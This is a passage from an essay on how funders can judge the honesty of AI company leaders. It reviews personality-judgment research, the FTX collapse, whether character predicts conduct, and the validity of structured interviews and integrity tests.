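|---|---|---|
| Strangers | .12 | .18 |
| Incidental acquaintances, such as classmates | .23 | .32 |
| Work colleagues | .31 | .24 |
| Friends | .39 | .51 |
| Family | .50 | .57 |

Agreement between strangers' ratings and a person's self-rating was about equally low whether the strangers saw photographs, watched videos or talked to the person.

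Closeness improves accuracy more than frequent contact does. Colleagues had typically known the person for two and a half years and saw them often, but they judged Conscientiousness no better than classmates who had known the person for a few months at most. Classmates even appeared more accurate, though with only about ten studies of each group, that may well be chance. Parents had known the person longest, yet they agreed with the person's self-ratings less than spouses did, at .37 against .53 for Agreeableness. Roommates agreed at .43, while people who only lived in the same house or dormitory agreed at .21.

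Closeness could help because friends confide in each other, or because they see each other in private. Connelly and Ones describe a 2003 study in which Kurtz and Sherker followed students who had not known each other before becoming roommates. After two weeks their agreement was modest on every trait except Conscientiousness, but after 15 weeks it was about as high as among friends or family. How well the roommates got on made no difference. This suggests that seeing someone in private can make up for a lack of intimacy, at least when people live in the same room.

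Few people who have to decide whether to trust a developer are in that position. A director who attends quarterly board meetings is probably most like a colleague, but has less contact than most colleagues do. An investor who has met the founder three times is more like a stranger.

Agreeableness remained harder to judge than Conscientiousness even for friends and family. Connelly and Ones found that this was because each friend or relative interprets the person's behaviour according to how much they like the person, not because disagreeable people hide the trait, as Funder's model would suggest. Friends and relatives have seen plenty of relevant behaviour, yet two members of the same family judging the same person's Agreeableness agree at only .31. If liking has a similar influence on judgments of honesty, as seems likely for such an evaluative trait, people who know a leader well will still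 disagree about the leader's honesty.

### Evidence about honesty itself

Agreeableness and Conscientiousness are only rough stand-ins for honesty, because a dishonest person can be pleasant and careful. In *Meta-Analytic Investigations of the HEXACO Personality Inventory(-Revised)*, Moshagen, Thielmann and colleagues (2019) analysed data on 316,133 people who had taken the main questionnaire for measuring Honesty-Humility. The trait correlated moderately with Agreeableness and only weakly with the questionnaire's other traits, including Conscientiousness. They also found that people's ratings of their own traits on the questionnaire agreed closely with other people's ratings of them, so ordinary observers appear able to judge honesty at least to some extent.

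Cohen and colleagues looked at the question more directly in *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character*. They surveyed pairs of people who knew each other well about two moral traits, Honesty-Humility and guilt proneness (how readily someone feels guilty about doing wrong). People assumed that their partner's character resembled their own, so honest people tended to think their partners honest. This could produce agreement without insight, because an honest person with an honest friend will be right by accident. But agreement remained moderately high after they removed the effects of similarity and assumed similarity, which suggests that acquaintances can detect moral character to some extent. Even so, scrupulous funders may be the most inclined to assume that a founder is scrupulous too.

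Research on "dark" traits supports the same conclusion. Machiavellianism is a callous and manipulative pursuit of one's own interests, psychopathy combines impulsive, antisocial behaviour with a lack of empathy or remorse, and narcissism is grandiose self-regard. *Assessing the dark personality traits with observer reports* (Rico-Bordera, Pineda and colleagues, 2024) combined 24 studies and found that agreement between people's ratings of themselves and others' ratings of them was .47 for psychopathy, .44 for narcissism and .41 for Machiavellianism. This is about as high as friends achieve on ordinary traits, though the researchers had thought it might be lower because people have good reason to conceal dark traits.

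Most of the observers in those studies, however, were friends, relatives or romantic partners, and agreement on psychopathy and Machiavellianism was higher when the observer knew the person better. In one of the studies, the observers were other people on Facebook, and agreement was only .09 for psychopathy and .12 for Machiavellianism. For observers who know a chief executive mainly through public posts and interviews, agreement is probably closer to those figures than to .47.

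### Checking judgments against behaviour

All these figures depend on self-ratings, and dishonest people have a reason to claim to be honest. Rico-Bordera and colleagues warn that people with strong dark traits may be especially likely to present themselves favorably. This could distort the results in either direction. If a manipulator claims to be honest and a friend knows better, the friend is right but the two ratings disagree. If the friend believes the claim, the ratings agree but both are wrong.

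The distortion seems fairly small when ordinary people answer a researcher's questionnaire. Connelly and Ones describe a 1998 study in which McCrae and colleagues interviewed married couples about their conflicting ratings of one spouse. Usually the two had read the question differently or had different incidents in mind, and almost nobody mentioned faking.

Self-rated honesty also predicts conduct, on average. *Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?* describes six studies, using several cheating tasks, in which people who rated themselves lower on Honesty-Humility cheated more, and a large re-analysis of earlier data that found a medium-to-large effect. There are exceptions, such as the experiment in *Memory-Based Deception Detection*, where people who chose to cheat scored only slightly lower than people who played fair (3.18 against 3.30), a difference that could easily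 have been chance. So self-ratings contain real information about honesty, but the people in these studies had little to gain by lying on the questionnaire, and a chief executive whose funding depended on the answers would have much more to gain.

Studies that predict behaviour avoid the problem, and their results are encouraging for people who know someone well. Connelly and Ones found that a single observer's rating of Conscientiousness predicted job performance better than the person's own rating, with a validity of .29 compared with .20. They left out cases in which the same supervisor had rated both personality and performance, because including them would have inflated the figure. Cohen and colleagues found that low moral character was associated with delinquency, unethical decisions and misconduct at work, whether the ratings came from the people themselves or from their partners.

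But people may be judging something narrower than honesty. In experiments that tested trust directly, Siuda found that participants who had only a short time to get acquainted could not tell who would be trustworthy. Participants who already knew each other could, largely by asking themselves whether they had a good relationship with the person. But these same participants could not tell who would be trustworthy towards people in general.

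This finding is a problem for anyone who vouches for a founder. An early investor may rightly believe, from long experience, that the founder would never cheat them, yet have no particular insight into how the founder would treat a regulator, a rival or the public. The manager in Mayer and colleagues' example was generous to a favourite employee at everyone else's expense, so that employee would have given the manager an excellent reference.

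Even the studies that measure behaviour can hide a failure to detect skilled deceivers, because a correlation summarises accuracy over everybody and such people are too rare to affect it much. Suppose ratings normally correlate with honesty at .50, but one leader in fifty is two standard deviations less honest than average and seems one standard deviation more honest than average. The correlation for the whole group would still be about .44. A funder could therefore have good reason to trust a method of judging people in general, even though it fails badly on the person who would do the most damage.

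### Pooling several judges

If one person's impression is unreliable, it seems sensible to ask several people and average their ratings. Each rating reflects both what all the judges perceive and what is peculiar to one judge, such as a personal liking or a bad mood. Averaging cancels much of the individual part and keeps the shared part.

The benefit follows from a short calculation. Let r be one judge's validity and let ρ be the interrater reliability. If every judge's ratings have the same spread, the average of k judges' ratings has a variance of (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k times that of a single judge's. Its covariance with the truth (how far the two vary together) stays the same. The validity of the average is therefore

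r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

and the reliability of the average, by a related rule called the Spearman–Brown formula, is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Connelly and Ones give .30 as a typical interrater reliability for personality, which is low. Two people's ratings of someone's ability or job performance usually correlate at .52 to .85, so judges agree much more about competence than about character. The table applies the formulas to strangers' judgments of Agreeableness, using r = .12 and treating self-ratings as the truth.

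| Number of strangers | Reliability of their average | Validity of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .30 | .12 |
| 2 | .46 | .15 |
| 5 | .68 | .18 |
| 10 | .81 | .20 |
| 100 | .98 | .22 |

Ten strangers together produce a rating so reliable that another ten would give nearly the same one, but it is still a poor guide to the person. With a validity of .20, it would put two people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 54% for a single stranger's rating. Adding more judges hardly helps, because validity approaches a limit of r/√ρ, or about .22. Connelly and Ones, using slightly different figures for reliability, put the limit at .23.

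Strangers agree with one another more than they agree with the person they are judging because they all see the same face, hear the same confident manner and apply the same stereotypes. Averaging their judgments removes individual quirks, but it can't add information about behaviour that none of them has seen. If everyone on an investment committee feels good about a founder after a presentation, their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems.

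The calculation also assumes that the judges form their opinions separately. If ten strangers discuss the founder first, and their ratings come to correlate at .60 without any of them becoming more accurate, the validity of their average falls to .15. Investors and funders who know each other, read the same profiles and pass on the same stories may lose much of the benefit of combining their judgments.

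Averaging judgments works much better when the judges know the person. For Agreeableness, Connelly and Ones put the limit on accuracy at .53 for work colleagues, .60 for friends and .91 for family, though the family figure rests on a very large correction because relatives disagree with each other so much. These judges have seen plenty of relevant behaviour and differ mainly in how they interpret it, and averaging removes that kind of error. One colleague's judgment, at .31, is more accurate than the average of any number of strangers' judgments, and the average of three friends' judgments would reach roughly .5.

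A funder would therefore learn more from speaking to a few people who have worked closely with a chief executive than from bringing more colleagues to the next meeting. If the leader chooses those people, they will probably be admirers, which is also a problem with formal reference checks. If Siuda is right that people mainly know how someone treats them, the most useful group would include people with different relationships to the leader, such as a former subordinate, a business partner from a deal that went badly, and someone who had nothing to offer the leader.

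## Whether these findings carry over to heads of AI companies

Most research on judging honesty uses students and ordinary adults, and researchers usually check the judgments within minutes or weeks. Heads of AI companies have spent years persuading investors, recruits and journalists. The people judging them often want something from them, such as a grant or a partnership. A funder also needs to predict decisions that may come years later and matter far more than anything in an experiment. Any of these differences could make judgments more or less accurate than they are in the laboratory.

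### Practised leaders

Narcissistic people have a small advantage in becoming leaders. Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015), in *Narcissism and Leadership*, combined 18 samples in which people rated who seemed like a leader, mostly among undergraduates in exercises such as leaderless group discussions. Narcissism correlated at .16 with seeming like a leader, but at only .03 with how effective working leaders were. The advantage may wear off as people get to know a narcissist. The correlation was .18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and .09 when they had known them longer, although the difference could be due to chance.

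A correlation of .16 is too weak to show that most leaders are narcissists. If the relationship is linear, someone two standard deviations above average in seeming like a leader would be only about a third of a standard deviation above average in narcissism. Groups may also be drawn to extraversion rather than to narcissism itself. Grijalva and colleagues attribute narcissists' advantage to extraversion, which correlates at .55 with narcissism and at .33 with seeming like a leader. Multiplying these figures gives .18, enough to account for the whole effect. Many heads of AI companies are also founders, who appointed themselves rather than being chosen over rivals by a group. They then attracted money and staff, and studies of student discussions are only a loose guide to who succeeds at that.

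Being outgoing makes people seem capable, but it doesn't seem to make strangers trust them. In two experiments with the trust game, about 550 players read a short description of a partner. They were much more likely to send money if the partner was described as kind and helpful, but describing the partner as sociable made no significant difference. In another study, 206 students solved puzzles in small groups for about 20 minutes. They rated outgoing groupmates as more competent but were no more willing to trust them with money, though they were slightly more willing to trust agreeable ones.

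People can easily exaggerate how agreeable they are. When players learned that a partner would see their answers to a personality questionnaire before deciding whether to send them money, they rated themselves half a point more agreeable on a seven-point scale than players whose answers stayed private. They didn't claim to be more outgoing, so they seem to have known which trait would earn trust.

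Self-presentation also works in job interviews. Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi (2009), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, found that applicants' tactics for making a good impression influenced interviewers' ratings more than they predicted job performance, especially in unstructured interviews. Questionnaires designed to catch people who present themselves too favourably offer little protection. Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2024), in *Filling in the missing pieces*, tested such scales on 1,916 people and found that they did not predict who cheated.

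Leaders may also gain by claiming more integrity than they have. In *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023) argue from six studies with 3,545 participants that people can do better socially by condemning all lies and then lying anyway than by admitting that lying is sometimes justified. If this applies to company promises, a chief executive who vows never to release an unsafe model may win more trust than one who truthfully explains when the company might take a risk.

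Repeated selection also makes a good impression less informative. Suppose that honest founders make a good impression in 90% of meetings. Half of dishonest founders are skilled liars who do equally well, and the other half make a good impression only 30% of the time. At a first meeting, a dishonest founder therefore has a 60% chance of making a good impression, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Now suppose that a founder must impress three investors in a row to meet a fourth. About 73% of the skilled liars get through, but only 3% of the unskilled ones. Nearly all the dishonest founders whom the fourth investor meets are therefore skilled, and they have an 88% chance of making a good impression. A good impression at that meeting is almost no evidence of honesty (a ratio of 1.02), although reaching the meeting is some evidence (a ratio of about 1.9).

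On the other hand, a chief executive with a long career may have 15 years of dated promises, interviews and court filings, so a funder can compare what the leader said with what happened. There may also be hundreds of former colleagues to ask. This evidence is imperfect, because communications staff write many public statements, and former employees may own shares in the company or have signed agreements not to criticise it. Practised leaders are probably harder to judge from a meeting than the people in the experiments were, but easier to judge from their record and from people who have worked with them.

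### Judges with stakes and ties

Funders and business partners often have reason to hope that the person they are judging is honest, unlike participants in a lie-detection experiment. An investor who doubts a founder may lose a deal immediately, while the harm from misplaced trust comes later and falls partly on other people. Belonging to the same movement or social circle makes doubt harder still, because people tend to assume that others' morals resemble their own, and anyone who voices suspicion risks losing friends as well as money.

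The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows how these pressures can work. Sam Bankman-Fried founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and FTX in 2019. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and said he was making money to give it away. By January 2022, investors valued FTX at $32 billion. That November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them because about $8 billion of their money had gone to Alameda. Bankman-Fried pleaded not guilty and told the jury that he had made mistakes but had not defrauded anyone. The jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023. A judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, and he appealed.

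Some investors in FTX had relied heavily on their impression of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. In 2022 the venture capital firm Sequoia published a profile on its website describing how its partners had exchanged delighted messages about him while he pitched to them by video. Sequoia invested about $214 million and later said it had investigated FTX rigorously. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, spent about eight months on its checks before investing $275 million in total. After FTX collapsed, Temasek said its belief in Bankman-Fried's judgment and leadership, formed from dealing with him and talking to others, appeared to have been misplaced. Alfred Lin, a partner at Sequoia, said he found it hard that he had worked with Bankman-Fried for a year and a half after investing and still hadn't seen the problem.

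Effective altruists had other reasons to trust Bankman-Fried. He shared their ideas and vocabulary, drove a Toyota Corolla, and was giving large sums to causes they cared about. By September 2022 his charitable Future Fund had committed about $160 million, some of it to research on AI safety. As a result, many people's jobs and plans depended on him. In March 2022, Elon Musk asked the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried. MacAskill replied that he very much did, according to messages later included in court filings. After the collapse, MacAskill wrote that he had trusted Bankman-Fried, and that if Bankman-Fried had lied and misused customers' money, he had betrayed that trust.

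It is still unclear how much of Bankman-Fried's unworldly image was deliberate. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty to fraud, testified that he thought his unkempt hair was valuable. Bankman-Fried testified that he had been too busy and lazy to cut it.

The most direct warnings about Bankman-Fried came from people who had worked with him. In early 2018, Alameda's other managers tried to force him out, failed, and left along with about half the staff. Tara Mac Aulay, a co-founder, later said that concerns about risk management and business ethics were part of the reason. Some of Alameda's lenders, who also had ties to effective altruism, took much of their money back. *Time* reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned several leaders of the movement that Bankman-Fried was unethical, duplicitous and negligent. Effective Ventures, a charity at the centre of the movement,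 hired a law firm to investigate and said the firm found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud.

Alameda later found most of the cryptocurrency it had lost track of during the dispute, returned to profit, and gave rise to one of the largest exchanges in the world. This success was good evidence of Bankman-Fried's competence, but little evidence of whether the complaints about his honesty were true. Still, it seemed to prove the critics wrong, and people who heard about the dispute afterwards could easily put it down to a clash of personalities.

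Other warning signs were public. In a podcast in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing, with some qualifications, to take the bet and keep taking it. Anyone could also see, without any skill at judging character, that he had a conflict of interest, because he controlled both an exchange and a trading firm that did business on it. FTX's major investors had no seat on its board.

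Some effective altruists argue that people who received Bankman-Fried's donations had no particular reason to investigate him, because that was the job of the investors who gave him money. This seems a fair defence of someone who received a small grant, but it is less convincing for people who vouched for him, since others relied on their word.

Ties to a leader mostly make judgment harder, because they give people reasons not to look for bad news and to explain it away when they hear it. Having money at stake should make judgments more accurate in one respect, because an investor risking $200 million can afford accountants and investigators. But FTX's investors carried out checks and still missed the fraud.

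Still, the FTX case isn't enough to tell how often experienced people misjudge a founder's honesty. To estimate that, a researcher would need to list every founder the same investors had judged honest and find out how many deceived them. One fraud among 500 such founders would mean an error rate of 0.2%, while one among five would mean 20%. FTX would have made the same headlines in either case. The researcher would also need to know how many honest founders the investors had wrongly turned away, and those mistakes almost never become news.

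The warnings are hard to assess for the same reason. Some honest founders have probably had bitter disputes with colleagues too, so a walkout by half the staff may be weaker evidence of dishonesty than it looks in retrospect. Nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio without knowing how common such walkouts are among honest and dishonest founders.

### Does character predict conduct?

A funder could judge a leader's character correctly and still be wrong about what the leader will do. In the 1920s, the psychologists Hartshorne and May gave large samples of children opportunities to lie, cheat and steal. A child's honesty in one situation correlated only about .20 with their honesty in another, according to *Moral Character* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook. Hartshorne and May concluded that there was no single trait of honesty. In 1968, Walter Mischel made a similar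 argument about personality in general, pointing out that measures of a trait seldom correlated above about .30 with behaviour in a particular situation.

One reply is that Hartshorne and May misread their own results. Jones (2017) cites a 1963 reanalysis by Burton, which found that people who were dishonest in one way tended to be dishonest in others. Seymour Epstein made a more general reply in 1979. A single act depends on mood and circumstance as well as character, just as the answer to one exam question depends on luck as well as knowledge. If researchers average many acts, the effects of mood and circumstance largely cancel out.

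The formulas for averaging several judges' ratings also work for averaging one person's acts. If any two acts correlate at .20, the average of k acts correlates with the average of another k acts at .20k / (1 + .20(k − 1)). Its correlation with a single further act is √.20 times the square root of that figure.

| Number of past acts | Correlation with the average of the same number of later acts | Correlation with one later act |
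|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .20 |
| 5 | .56 | .33 |
| 20 | .83 | .41 |
| 100 | .96 | .44 |

Epstein's argument is therefore a strong defence of character, but it helps less in predicting one crucial decision. A hundred past acts are an excellent guide to someone's average honesty over the next hundred. Yet even the average of an unlimited number of past acts would correlate with the next act at only about .45. A long record is more useful to a partner who expects years of ordinary dealings with a developer than to a government worried about whether the developer's leader will conceal one alarming test result.

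Newer studies support Epstein. The handbook chapter describes research by Meindl and colleagues, who asked students to report their own honesty, compassion and fairness over nine days. Behaviour at one time of day correlated with later behaviour that day at .35 to .74, and averages from the two halves of the study correlated at .66 to .97. Self-reports may exaggerate consistency, because people like to think of themselves as consistent. Bollich and colleagues instead had coders classify recorded snippets of speech, and they also found correlations above .47 for behaviour such as expressing gratitude or blaming others.

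Consistency is also higher when the situations are alike. In *Cheat, cheat, repeat* (2024), Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues gave 1,916 people three opportunities to cheat, up to three years apart. The tasks differed, and the reward was sometimes money and sometimes a chance to avoid tedious work, but people could always gain by lying without anyone being able to prove it. In most comparisons, those who cheated once were much more likely to cheat again. In the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?*, Thielmann said that earlier researchers had found little consistency because they compared very different situations, and cautioned against generalising too freely from one situation to another.

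Researchers can measure cheating in such tasks without identifying who cheated. Participants might roll a die or toss coins in private and claim a prize if they get a particular result. If an honest person would win with probability p, and a proportion d of people would claim the prize whatever the result, then the proportion claiming it is d + (1 − d)p. With p = 25%, for example, a claim rate of 45% implies that about 27% of people were prepared to lie.

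Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, used this method to reanalyse 16 studies with 5,002 responses, and estimated that 26% of people were prepared to lie. The figure was 38% for people one standard deviation below average in Honesty-Humility and 15% for people one standard deviation above. The difference did not shrink when researchers measured the trait at least two weeks before the task, so it probably isn't due to people trying to match their earlier answers. No other broad personality trait improved the prediction after accounting for Honesty-Humility, including agreeableness, the trait that made strangers trust each other.

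Even among fairly honest people, roughly one in seven would lie when nobody could catch them, usually for about five euros. Somewhat reassuringly, Heck and colleagues cite experiments in which much larger rewards made little difference to how many people cheated. But no experiment offers anyone control of a company or a lead in developing AI. The situation can also change how much character matters. Markowitz (2021) tested 114 people in conditions that encouraged or discouraged cheating and found that the effects of personality differed between the conditions.

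The sceptics' case also rests on experiments in which minor details changed how people behaved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one in which participants heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those who were with a stranger who did nothing. In another, 88% of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped someone pick up dropped papers, compared with 4% of those who hadn't. Other researchers had trouble replicating this second result. People also seem to help more reliably in real life than in the laboratory. Researchers who watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts found that at least one bystander intervened in 91% of them.

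Evidence about executives suggests that some traits carry over from private life to business. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2014), in *Executives' 'Off-the-Job' Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, searched for past legal infractions by chief executives and finance chiefs, ranging from traffic violations to drug offences and domestic violence. Executives with a record were more likely to be named by the US financial regulator for fraudulent reporting. Their companies were no more likely to make unintentional errors, so the records seem to reflect the executives' own willingness to break rules rather than general sloppiness in the company.

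This result warrants caution for three reasons. The samples were small because background checks are expensive, they included only frauds that the regulator had detected and acted on, and certain companies might attract certain kinds of executives. Davidson and colleagues report that the results held up under several tests for the last two problems.

Davidson (2020), in *Executives’ Legal Records and the Deterrent Effect of Corporate Governance*, avoids some of these difficulties by comparing executives within the same company. Those with a legal record made higher profits from trading its shares, and the profits rose with the seriousness of the offence. Company rules barring trades at sensitive times reduced the profits of executives who had only traffic offences, but seemingly not of those with more serious records. This weakens the hope that internal rules will make up for a leader's character,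 though the study concerns share trading, not safety. Court records are also useful to funders because a leader's charm can't change them.

### Does power change people?

A leader who was honest before gaining power may not stay honest, but much of the best-known evidence for this is weak. In Zimbardo's 1971 prison experiment, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, but critics have raised serious concerns about the experiment, and some want it removed from textbooks because of them. A 2010 study reported that standing in an expansive "power pose" raised people's testosterone and made them take more risks. A larger replication in 2015 reproduced neither effect, though it found that the pose made people feel more powerful. Many other experiments on power only ask people to remember a time when they had it.

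Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) used a more realistic method in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*. They put participants in charge of dividing money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could take more for themselves, which reduced the group's total, and they did so more when they had more followers or more options. In a second study, with 240 participants, more honest leaders behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the corrupting effect of power.

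*Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) found that feeling powerful made people more selfish if being moral was not an important part of their identity, and less selfish if it was. None of the participants had anything like the power of someone running a leading AI company, so the study is little help in estimating how large any change in such a leader would be. But it does give funders a reason to be careful with an opinion formed years ago, when the leader ran a small laboratory. Because people don't always act in line with their character, predicting a leader's conduct is generally harder than the figures for judging character suggest, though knowing how the leader behaved in similar situations can help.

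### From the leader to the company

Leaders influence a company partly through the people and rules they put in place. Davidson and colleagues also examined chief executives who owned expensive cars, boats and houses. These executives were no more likely than others to commit fraud themselves, but fraud by other insiders and reporting errors were both more common at their companies. The difference from other companies grew the longer they stayed. The researchers found some evidence that over time these executives appointed finance chiefs with similar tastes, executives' pay became more dependent on the share price, and the board's monitoring weakened. A funder who asked only whether the chief executive would lie might miss these risks.

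If one chief executive in eight left each year, about half would still be in the job after five years. A successor would take over the models, data and computing power, but might not share the principles that persuaded funders to help pay for them.

Staff and investors can limit what a leader does, or support a leader whom others are trying to stop. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed the board to reinstate him. Staff may also carry out orders they would never have given. In Milgram's experiments on obedience, 65% of participants obeyed instructions to keep increasing what they believed were electric shocks to another person, up to the maximum. But when two authority figures gave conflicting orders, participants stopped almost immediately. If the same is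 true in companies, a director or senior scientist who openly objects to a dangerous decision may make it easier for employees to refuse.

Even a sincere leader faces pressure from rivals. A chief executive who delays a release for safety reasons may lose customers and staff to a company that doesn't. Developers have revised some of their safety promises. Investors can add to the pressure, since they may need the company to grow quickly to justify what they paid for their shares.

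Some people who follow AI companies closely think outsiders worry too much about leaders' intentions. They think a leader's willingness to take dangerous risks to gain power matters more, whatever the power is for. Few leaders would knowingly endanger the public out of selfishness, but many could convince themselves their company needs to get ahead for everyone's good. Good intentions may even make this easier, because a leader who believes rivals are reckless has an unselfish reason to race them. By this reasoning, a developer inside a large, profitable company could be safer than an independent one with more idealistic leaders, because it already has money and computing power and so has less to gain from taking dangerous risks.

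Others reply that intentions help determine which risks a leader will take. People differ in how easily power corrupts them, and those who resist corruption can set up incentives that help their colleagues do the same. If only incentives mattered, it would be hard to explain why anyone ever creates good ones. Such people are hard to find, because the ambition and self-belief needed to build a major company may not often go with humility. Leaders also need good judgment, because someone with excellent motives can still underestimate a danger or ignore evidence against a favourite plan.

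The reply is right that intentions matter, but a funder can probably check a leader's appetite for risk more easily. The funder can look for times when the leader could have gained money, speed or control by putting other people in danger, and find out what the leader chose. There is often evidence of such choices in contracts, release dates and the memories of colleagues who disagreed, whereas a leader's motives may be unclear even to the leader.

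## Structured ways of assessing a person's integrity

A funder who doubts their own impression of a founder can use a structured assessment, in which the questions, the scoring and the way of combining scores are fixed in advance. Employers have chosen staff this way for decades, and psychologists have compared the scores with people's later performance, so structured assessments are much easier to evaluate than a funder's hunches. But most of the people in these studies were ordinary employees, and most of the studies measured job performance rather than honesty.

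### Building and scoring a structured interview

The designer of a structured interview first lists situations in which people do the job well or badly, and then writes questions about them. Some questions are about what the candidate did in the past, and others are about what they would do in an imagined case. According to *Structured Interviews*, guidance from the US Office of Personnel Management, interviewers ask every candidate the same questions in the same order and judge all the answers by the same standards.

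The standards often take the form of sample answers. A funder who wants to know whether a chief executive keeps promises might ask, "Tell me about a promise that became expensive to keep," and use a scale like this invented one:

| Score | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Can't think of one, or broke the promise and kept quiet about it |
| 3 | Broke the promise but told the people affected before they found out |
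| 5 | Kept the promise at a real cost, and names people who can confirm it |

The names matter because questions help to expose lies mainly when the answers can be checked.

Each interviewer scores every topic separately. OPM recommends giving the topics equal weight unless there is a documented reason not to, and expects a panel to reach a consensus on its ratings. Interviewers who discuss a candidate before scoring may come to agree without becoming more accurate, so a funder would do better to have them write down their scores before they talk, and then average the scores.

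In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind. One founder might talk about safety for an hour and another about revenue, which makes the two hard to compare. An interviewer who likes a founder also tends to ask questions that confirm the good impression, and an articulate founder can steer the conversation away from awkward subjects.

Structure doesn't stop people from lying, though. Candidates who work out what a question is meant to measure tend to score higher, and any chief executive could see what the question about promises is for.

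### How well the methods predict job performance

For many years, the standard figures on how well hiring methods predict job performance came from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the evidence and cut most of the estimates by .10 to .20. The table uses figures from their follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). The last column converts these figures to the chance that the higher-scoring of two random people is the better performer.

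| Method | 1998 validity | Revised validity | Validity in the weakest tenth of settings | Chance of ranking two people correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | below .18 | 64% |
| Biographical data | .35 | .38 | below .26 | 62% |
| Integrity test | .41 | .31 | below .05 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | below −.01 | 56% |

The biographical data are answers to factual questions about someone's past, such as how long they stayed in each job. The version in the table scores each answer by how well earlier employees who gave that answer turned out. Barrett and Doverspike (2023) estimate in *Rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic* that building such a questionnaire takes about 400 current employees and six months. There are far fewer than 400 heads of leading AI developers, so nobody could build one for them.

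The fourth column shows how much validity depends on the quality of the particular interview or test. Structured interviews have the highest average validity, at .42, but the middle 80% of settings range from .18 to .66. A funder who quickly writes five questions before a meeting shouldn't assume that they will match the average.

The earlier figures were too high because of a statistical correction. Suppose a firm hires only people who interview well. Everyone whose work the firm can later observe then has a high interview score, and with so little variation in the scores, they correlate weakly with performance even if interviews are useful. This problem is called range restriction. If scores are U times as spread out among applicants as among the people hired, and the correlation among those hired is r, the usual estimate of the correlation for all applicants is

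rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

*The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994), the source of the old interview figures, combined 245 results covering 86,311 people. For structured interviews, the correlation with supervisors' ratings was .37 after correcting for the ratings' unreliability. The paper estimated that interview scores were 1.47 times as spread out among applicants as among the people hired, and correcting for this difference raises the correlation to about .51.

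But they had measured U in only 14 of the studies, and those measurements usually come from firms that hired people using the method under study. In about 80% of studies of hiring methods, researchers test existing employees whom the firm chose in some other way. Those employees' scores usually vary almost as much as applicants' scores, so a large correction for restricted range is too large. Sackett and colleagues therefore left results uncorrected when they had no sound estimate of the restriction.

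Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) call the revision "flawed and misleading" in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*. Their main complaint is that it corrects some methods for range restriction and not others, so a difference between two methods may reflect only the corrections. They also object to ranking interviews, a way of gathering information, alongside traits such as cognitive ability. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) reply in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* that most of these complaints have nothing to do with their rule about when to make corrections. In an earlier reply to critics, they argued that severe restriction is rare among existing employees, because it would require a firm to have been very selective using a method that correlated at about .70 or more with the one under study.

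A funder doesn't need to settle this dispute. Structured interviews do better than unstructured ones in both the old and new figures, but neither set shows them to be close to accurate enough for a funder to rely safely on a single judgment.

A bigger problem for a funder is that all these figures concern job performance, mostly as rated by supervisors. A supervisor may give high marks to an employee who meets every target by misleading customers. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* argues that interviews predict well partly because they ask about the same qualities that the later ratings measure, not just because they are structured. The .42 figure isn't evidence that an interview about integrity would predict honest conduct equally well, though it might.

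### Integrity tests

Integrity tests come closer to what a funder wants to know, because employers use them to predict theft and other misconduct. Sackett's *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection* describes three kinds, including overt and personality-based tests. In overt tests, candidates answer direct questions about dishonesty, including how common they think theft is, how harshly employers should punish it and what they have stolen. Personality-based tests measure traits that tend to accompany misconduct, such as thrill-seeking, hostility and trouble with authority.

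Conditional reasoning tests, the third kind, look like tests of logic. In one item, candidates read that American cars have become more reliable and have to explain why. They can answer that carmakers used to know less about building reliable cars, or that carmakers used to build bad ones on purpose to sell more repair parts. In theory, people prone to misconduct are quicker to see hostile motives in others, so they tend to pick the second answer.

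Candidates can fake the first two kinds of test. People score substantially better when researchers tell them to make themselves look good. Sackett points out that these tests still predict behaviour among real job applicants, so faking can't be common enough to make them useless. Conditional reasoning tests are harder to fake, but only while candidates don't know what the tests measure. Barrett and Doverspike, who specialise in testing for police and fire departments, warn that people can learn to score high on personality tests. A chief executive could afford much better coaching than a police applicant.

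Researchers disagree sharply about how well integrity tests work. In *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt combined 665 results and 576,460 data points and concluded that the tests were substantially valid for both job performance and misconduct. The 1998 summary took its figure of .41 from their work.

Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, repeated the analysis with stricter criteria for including studies. From 104 studies, they estimated a correlation of only .15 between test scores and job performance. Much of the research came from companies that sell the tests. Their studies averaged .27, compared with .12 for studies by other researchers.

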